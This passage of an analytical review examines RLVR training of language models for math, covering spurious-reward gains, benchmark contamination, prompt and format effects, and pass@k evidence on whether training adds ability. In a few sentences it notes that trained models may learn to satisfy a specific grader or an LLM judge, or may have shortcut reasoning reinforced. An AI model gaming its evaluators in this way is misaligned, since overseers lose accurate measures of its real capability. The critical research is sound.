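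It is harder to explain why a reward assigned by coin toss would favor code. A response with code is equally likely to get a positive or negative advantage, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which stops a positive advantage from raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, but still lets a negative advantage lower it. A rare token soon reaches this limit. A token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible, so this limit never stops it from rising. Over many updates, this should shift the model toward whatever it already tends to write.

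If that is right, removing the clipping should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues found no improvement on average without clipping, although individual runs sometimes improved a lot. Two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so the model had less opportunity to change in those runs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite when they trained the same model with similar settings. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could decline.

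Chen and colleagues also found that clipping took effect for about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This comparison doesn't settle whether clipping causes the gain, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while even a small bias from clipping can add up over hundreds of steps. Their unclipped runs are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary for a gain. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping, and they now state that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

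The evidence that training amplifies an existing habit is stronger than the evidence that clipping causes the amplification, but habits other than writing code are also involved. When Shao and colleagues gave rewards only to responses without Python, the format reward stopped working, while the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Rewarding responses without repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, which were unusually prone to repeating themselves.

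### Recalling the test questions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen much of MATH-500 before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the beginning of each test question and let them continue. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, in its original wording and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

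The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

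If random rewards mainly help a model recall answers, they should barely raise its score on new questions. The AIME results from Shao and colleagues fit this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which came out after the model, every reward except the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also tested randomly generated arithmetic with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 expressions for training and 300 for testing. The answers were long decimals, so the reward gave partial credit for close answers. True rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. I don't think it does, because the model is weak at this kind of arithmetic, so we would expect no gain even if strength were the explanation. The habit explanation also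 predicts no gain, if writing code without running it helps little with long decimals.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. During training on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned increasing probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 questions, even as it got worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from a trained Qwen model into the untrained one, layer by layer. This recovered many of the newly correct answers up to layer 20, after which recovery dropped sharply. The same procedure recovered almost nothing in Llama, but this is a weak comparison because Llama had gained little from such training and had little to recover.

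Contamination can't be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues list MinervaMath as one of the two tests with the most dramatic changes under these rewards, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of only one of its 272 questions. The model might remember some answers without remembering the exact wording of the questions, but that would be hard to show.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained checkpoints saved at different points in OLMo-2-7B's development, using newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, although it couldn't have memorized the test. It came from the start of mid-training, a phase with more task-focused data, so it may have recently been trained on many similar problems.

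### Strength in general

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models can benefit from random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. Suppose $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct. With true rewards, the correct rollouts score above the group's mean by a total of

$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)=\frac{k(G-k)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues define *damage* as the part of this total that random rewards take away, and show that its average is also $k(G-k)/G$. For 16 rollouts, the average damage is 4 if half are correct and about 0.9 if 15 are. They argue that damage is smaller for a model that already solves most questions, and that such a model is therefore more likely to improve.

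But the two expressions are equal, so random rewards remove the entire signal on average, whatever the model's accuracy. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. This may explain why stronger models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they would rise.

In their experiments, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, though Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models got worse. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the larger model. On difficult AIME training questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving much, while QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model, improved early on.

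Chen and colleagues infer that contamination doesn't account for the gains. The small Qwen model's results show that contamination isn't enough by itself. But the distilled Llama is a poor counterexample, because they note that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The distilled Llama was also limited to 8,192 tokens per response, so it may have gained partly by learning to finish within that limit.

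Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the rollouts explains who benefits. They took one OLMo checkpoint from the end of pretraining and a slightly later one from mid-training, and trained both on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. Each combination had 16 runs:

| Source of the responses | Earlier checkpoint's average gain | Later checkpoint's average gain |
|---|---|---|
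| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The damage formula depends only on how many responses are correct, so it can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more from the same responses. The second row is good evidence of this difference. The first row is much weaker evidence, because one run that went from 13.5% to 80.0% accounts for over 90% of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

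None of the three explanations fits all the results. Most plausibly, random updates sometimes push a model toward something it can already do but does inconsistently, perhaps writing code, recalling an answer or following format instructions. Which of these matters depends on the model and the test. Why the updates would help so often is still unclear.

### Low starting scores and answer format

Some of the gain may come from starting with a prompt that doesn't suit the model. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was placeholder text in mock Latin ("Lorem ipsum"), which contains no information about mathematics. The last column divides the score by the share of responses with a readable answer:

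| Prompt | Readable answers | MATH-500 score | Score among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 78.9% | 49.4% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 72.1% | 55.8% | 77% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 93.1% | 61.6% | 66% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo | 85.4% | 63.2% | 74% |
| Placeholder text | 84.1% | 68.8% | 82% |

With the default prompt, the grader couldn't read about a fifth of the answers. If training made all of them readable and they were right as often as the rest, the score would rise by 13 points, about as much as it did with the format reward. That estimate is probably too high, since a response without a readable answer is more likely to have gone wrong in other ways. The table also shows that the placeholder prompt made only slightly more of the answers readable, but the readable ones were right much more often, so format doesn't explain all of its effect on the score.

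The measured gain from training depends on the baseline. Compared with the placeholder prompt's score of 68.8%, random rewards added 2 points and true rewards nearly 10. This is a harsh comparison because that prompt happened to do very well, and Shao and colleagues found that randomly picked prompts don't always help. Even so, a 20-point gain isn't good evidence of better reasoning when changing the prompt can almost match it.

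Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The template substantially lowered the scores of the Qwen base models, which hadn't learned to use it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from training only brought it back to the score it got without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and checked the models' reported scores before training against official figures and the standardized evaluations in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Qwen's official figures come from prompts with a few worked examples, so Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing them with a trained model's score without examples isn't entirely fair. But they argue that if training really improves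 reasoning, it should still beat worked examples, which require no training.

Two other experiments help separate format from reasoning. On LiveMathBench, which was new to the model, Yan and colleagues found small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were true, wrong or random, as we would expect if training mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training data with random tokens. When they kept the instructions to solve a math problem and put the answer on a marked line, an OLMo checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5% on real problems. When the entire prompt was random, no run got above 23%. Since the training data had no math questions to practice on, the higher score presumably came from learning to make better use of the instructions.

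### Small tests and repeated runs

Many papers report gains on the 30 questions of a single AIME year. With one attempt at each of $n$ questions, a score of $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 50%, this gives:

| Test | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points |
| AMC | 83 | 5.5 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 points |

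A score of 15 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Testing a model on the same questions before and after training reduces the noise somewhat, because only questions whose result changed contribute to it. If training raises the score from 15 to 18, with five questions gained and two lost, the improvement is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is still almost 9.

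The 21-point gain from random rewards on MATH-500 is far too large to be this kind of noise, but a 3-point gain on AIME could easily be.

Researchers often sample several answers to each question and average them. This removes the luck of individual attempts but not the luck of which questions are on the exam. If question $i$ has a solve rate of $p_i$ and the model makes $k$ attempts at each, the squared standard error is

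$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right)$$

If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error for 30 questions falls from 9.1 points with one attempt per question to 5.9 with eight and 5.4 with 64, and more attempts can't bring it below 5.3. A claim about mathematics in general therefore needs more questions. More attempts are enough to compare two models on one particular exam, because the choice of questions then adds no error, and eight attempts per question leave a standard error of 2.6 points in each score.

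Training also adds randomness, which a larger test can't reduce. With random rewards, four of the eight runs from Mao and colleagues' best checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four account for most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Even with true rewards, four runs that all started at 2.5% from the end of pretraining finished anywhere from 61.5% to 90.5%.

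Reporting only the best run is misleading. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of eight will average 7 points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. Mao and colleagues open their abstract by comparing best runs, in which two checkpoints that both start at 3.5% reach 8.5% and 55%. Chen and colleagues compare models by their average improvement over six runs, which is more reliable. Choosing the best checkpoint within a run also inflates the result, unless researchers choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another.

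### Controls for a convincing result

The test should include questions written after the model's training data was collected. AIME 2025 met this condition for Qwen2.5 but doesn't for a model released in 2026. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so newer models aren't necessarily free of it. Reporting scores on old and new questions separately helps, because a gain that appears only on the old ones probably comes from recall.

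The result should also hold in more than one model family. Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model, and Qwen2.5 is the family that improved with almost any reward. An OLMo model is a useful second model to test because its training data is public, so researchers can search that data for the test questions.

A random-reward run with the same questions, prompt and number of steps shows how much of the gain was available without any information about correctness. In the original experiment on MATH-500, true rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is a much better estimate of the answer key's contribution than the full 29.1-point gain. The estimate isn't exact, because true rewards may also have produced some of their gain by encouraging the model to write code. Random-reward runs vary a lot, so the baseline needs several seeds of its own. A run that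 rewards only format can show how much the model gains just by making its answers readable.

Finally, a paper should use the same grader before and after training and report its name, version and settings, since graders disagree as often as Xin found. Grading the responses from before and after training again with a different program is an easy way to check whether the trained model has learned to write answers in the form that the original grader accepts.

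## Whether training adds ability or makes it more reliable

A gain can pass all of these controls and still have two very different explanations. The policy may have learned to solve questions that were beyond it, or it may have become more consistent on questions that it already solved now and then. Researchers try to tell the two apart with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, then

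$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $k=1$, pass@$k$ is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate per attempt from 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points and pass@256 by less than one point. A large rise in pass@256 would suggest that the model now solves questions it almost never solved before.

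Average pass@k on a test can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of two questions 2% of the time, and training raises the success rate on one to 40% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 20%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so guessing alone would give a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%.

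### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR. With one attempt per question ($k=1$), the trained models scored higher on all six mathematics tests. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. The pattern was the same for programming and image questions.

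In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. It fell partly because trained models give less varied responses. Sampling more randomly from the trained model raised pass@256 a little, but the base model's was still higher.

Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had a valid solution for five of the six questions they could judge clearly. Lucky guesses therefore don't fully explain the scores, although six AIME questions is a very small sample.

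They also draw a stronger conclusion, with thinner evidence, that the base model's samples already contain every line of reasoning the trained model uses. The base model predicted the trained model's text about as well as its own most typical responses, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. They also report that the base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 questions the trained model solved, which is better evidence that it can reach the same answers than that it uses the same reasoning.

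By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked reasoning beat its base model at every $k$. Pass@k can therefore detect a broad gain, so a flaw in the measure can't be the only reason the RLVR models didn't show one.

### Counting only valid reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that luck accounts for much of base models' ability to catch up with trained models in mathematics when both get many attempts. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with the version the DAPO team trained.

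The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. But on the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have seen in training. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC because the base model could solve most of those questions properly with enough attempts.

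Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each chain of thought several times. They report results under three rules, which accept a chain if one, most or all of the judgments are favorable. They also read cases in which a model gave a few correct answers but none of its reasoning was accepted, and they agreed with the rejections.

That check could catch sound reasoning that the judge wrongly rejected, but not flawed reasoning that it wrongly accepted, which matters more as $k$ grows. If a model gets 20 lucky answers in 1,024 attempts and the judge accepts one flawed argument in ten, there is an 88% chance that it accepts at least one of the 20. Such errors would probably help the base model more, because it guesses more, so they are unlikely to have created the gap. They would be a more serious problem if training made flawed reasoning more convincing.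 Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find errors.

AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems scored by tests rather than by a judge. A program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse with other programming models, so the result seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the measure.

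Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers should favor valid reasoning. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning ends in a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is $q\alpha+(1-q)\beta$. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation gives these average advantages in a large group:

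$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\quad \text{flawed: } \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes valid reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely. With $q=0.1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.05$, the advantage is +2.04 for valid reasoning and −0.23 for flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues call the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ the *Logic Prior*, because they think pretraining gives a model enough knowledge and logic to make it true.

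The assumption is reasonable for most questions, but the result only describes averages. For example, $\beta$ can be 0.05 even if one flawed response in twenty takes a shortcut that gives the right answer half the time. The shortcut's average advantage is then about +1.13, so training reinforces it along with the valid reasoning. The result also covers only the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

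In Wen and colleagues' reproduction of DAPO, after 400 steps, nearly every rollout gave the correct answer on the questions the policy had fully learned, but on the median question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of those rollouts. The groups of rollouts for these questions no longer give a training signal, so training can't remove the remaining flaws. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone and whether the reasoning affects the answer, and finds that outcome rewards aren't enough to ensure either.

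### How little text has to change

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for which choices make a trained model better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid that used the trained model's choice wherever its most likely next token differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

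| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappeared by 256 attempts. Its responses were twice as long on average, so the base model would have caught up sooner if both had used the same amount of computation.

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, but in the main experiment it recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it alone. The trained model also uses "Wait" often, but inserting that word by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the timing of pauses to check seems to matter much more than their number.

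Each token taken from the trained model affects everything the base model writes afterward, so the 4% figure understates the change. The hybrid's responses were almost as long as the trained model's.

The hybrid's pass@256 was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Training apparently produced decisions that help solve more problems, even though the trained model's own coverage was no wider than the base model's. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it is useful for studying training but is not a practical replacement for it.

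Coverage can also grow without such a hybrid. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose but pass@1024 usually fell. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

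Cheng and colleagues also sorted responses to 240 questions by the strategy they used. The trained Qwen model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the frequency of existing strategies can by itself widen or narrow coverage at a fixed number of attempts.

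Ability and reliability are hard to tell apart on problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds complex solutions out of smaller tasks the model can already do. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training makes each step 90% reliable, it solves the problem 35% of the time. On a test of whole problems, this improvement would look close to a new skill, even though the model could already do every step.

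### Longer training runs

Another objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that the runs they studied were too short. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The ProRL paper reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

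Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that those gains stopped after about 3,000 steps, and that mathematics scores then got worse with further training. The run had used 16 rollouts per question. When they raised this to 512, scores started improving again.

One possible reason is that a larger group is more likely to contain a correct rollout. The chance is pass@k with $k$ equal to the group size. For a question that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts, that is 1.6% with 16 rollouts and 40% with 512. Liu and colleagues give another reason. An update from a small sample can lower the probability of correct tokens that weren't in the sample, and their analysis shows that this effect shrinks as the sample grows. Yue and colleagues had raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 32, still far below 512. This helped slightly but didn't stop the base model from overtaking the trained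 one.

Fresh training questions can also restart progress. *RLVE* (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours and trained it on generated problems whose difficulty adapts to the policy. Its average over six reasoning tests rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing on the old data instead added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering questions carefully, because those that most need new reasoning tend to produce silent groups.

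Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied much larger runs. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including a single 100,000-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model. They describe accuracy $R$ after an amount of computation $C$ with the curve

$$R = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ the steepness. With $B=2$, the policy gets 80% of the total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Accuracy therefore levels off as training continues, and it does so predictably, since a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the large run closely matched the next 50,000.

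The ceiling, meaning the score at which training levels off, depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That gain is well above the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from repeated runs. Allowing longer responses also raised the ceiling. So a run that stops improving may have reached the limit of its settings rather than the limit of RLVR.

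But these curves don't settle the dispute, because Khatri and colleagues measured average accuracy over 16 attempts on 1,000 questions held out from the training set. A policy could follow such a curve for 100,000 hours just by becoming more reliable. Scores on AIME 2024 also kept rising during the run, but either explanation could account for that too.

Smaller runs have been less predictable outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350. The policy trained only on mathematics kept improving at a steady rate for each doubling of computation, while the one trained on mathematics and code started to level off. The curves predicted results well on mathematics tests but much worse on programming and planning.

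### Transfer to other kinds of questions

Training on mathematics should also help with science if it teaches a general skill. It sometimes does, but the results depend heavily on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same problems, but the Qwen and Gemma scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, a Qwen model trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions scored higher than the Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning. This was an exception, because imitation generally made models forget more than reinforcement learning did.

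Wen and colleagues found that DAPO training did not improve performance on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers. They blame the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with integer answers. Because Minerva differs from that data in both subject and answer format, the result can't show which difference prevented improvement.

The evidence on moving from multiple-choice to open questions is also mixed. *Beyond Multiple Choice* reports a decline, but one of Akter and colleagues' datasets led to a gain on MATH-500.

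None of these experiments tests whether training on short answers makes a model better at writing proofs. The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' finding that valid reasoning became more common on AIME problems. But every step of a proof must be valid, and in their reproduction of DAPO, the judge still rejected the reasoning in about 30% of the correct responses to a typical fully learned question. A model that writes good proofs isn't evidence that training on short answers helped either, because its developers may have trained it on proofs directly.

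### Competition scores in late 2026

The strongest models now solve nearly all the problems on some of the hardest tests with checkable answers. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The AIME, a contest for high-school students, is presumably too easy to measure much about models this strong.

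The rise from 5% to 97.6% in about 14 months doesn't show how much RLVR contributed, because the models at the two ends of that period may differ in size, pretraining data, imitation training, tools and the amount of computation they use per question. Some may also have been trained on similar problems. The starting model alone can make a large difference. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model trained with the same recipe outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one, even though it used only a sixth as much computation for reinforcement learning. Researchers need the same model before and after RLVR to isolate the effect of training or compare pass@k, but developers of the strongest models rarely release both versions.

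High scores on checkable questions may also be weak evidence of ability on other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their own open-ended evaluation, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

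METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar contrast. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

RLVR is a plausible cause of this gap because it needs a result that a program can check. But developers may also give mathematics and programming more attention and training data, which would produce a gap even without RLVR. The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated results on comparable open-ended tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to rerun their evaluations regularly as models improve.
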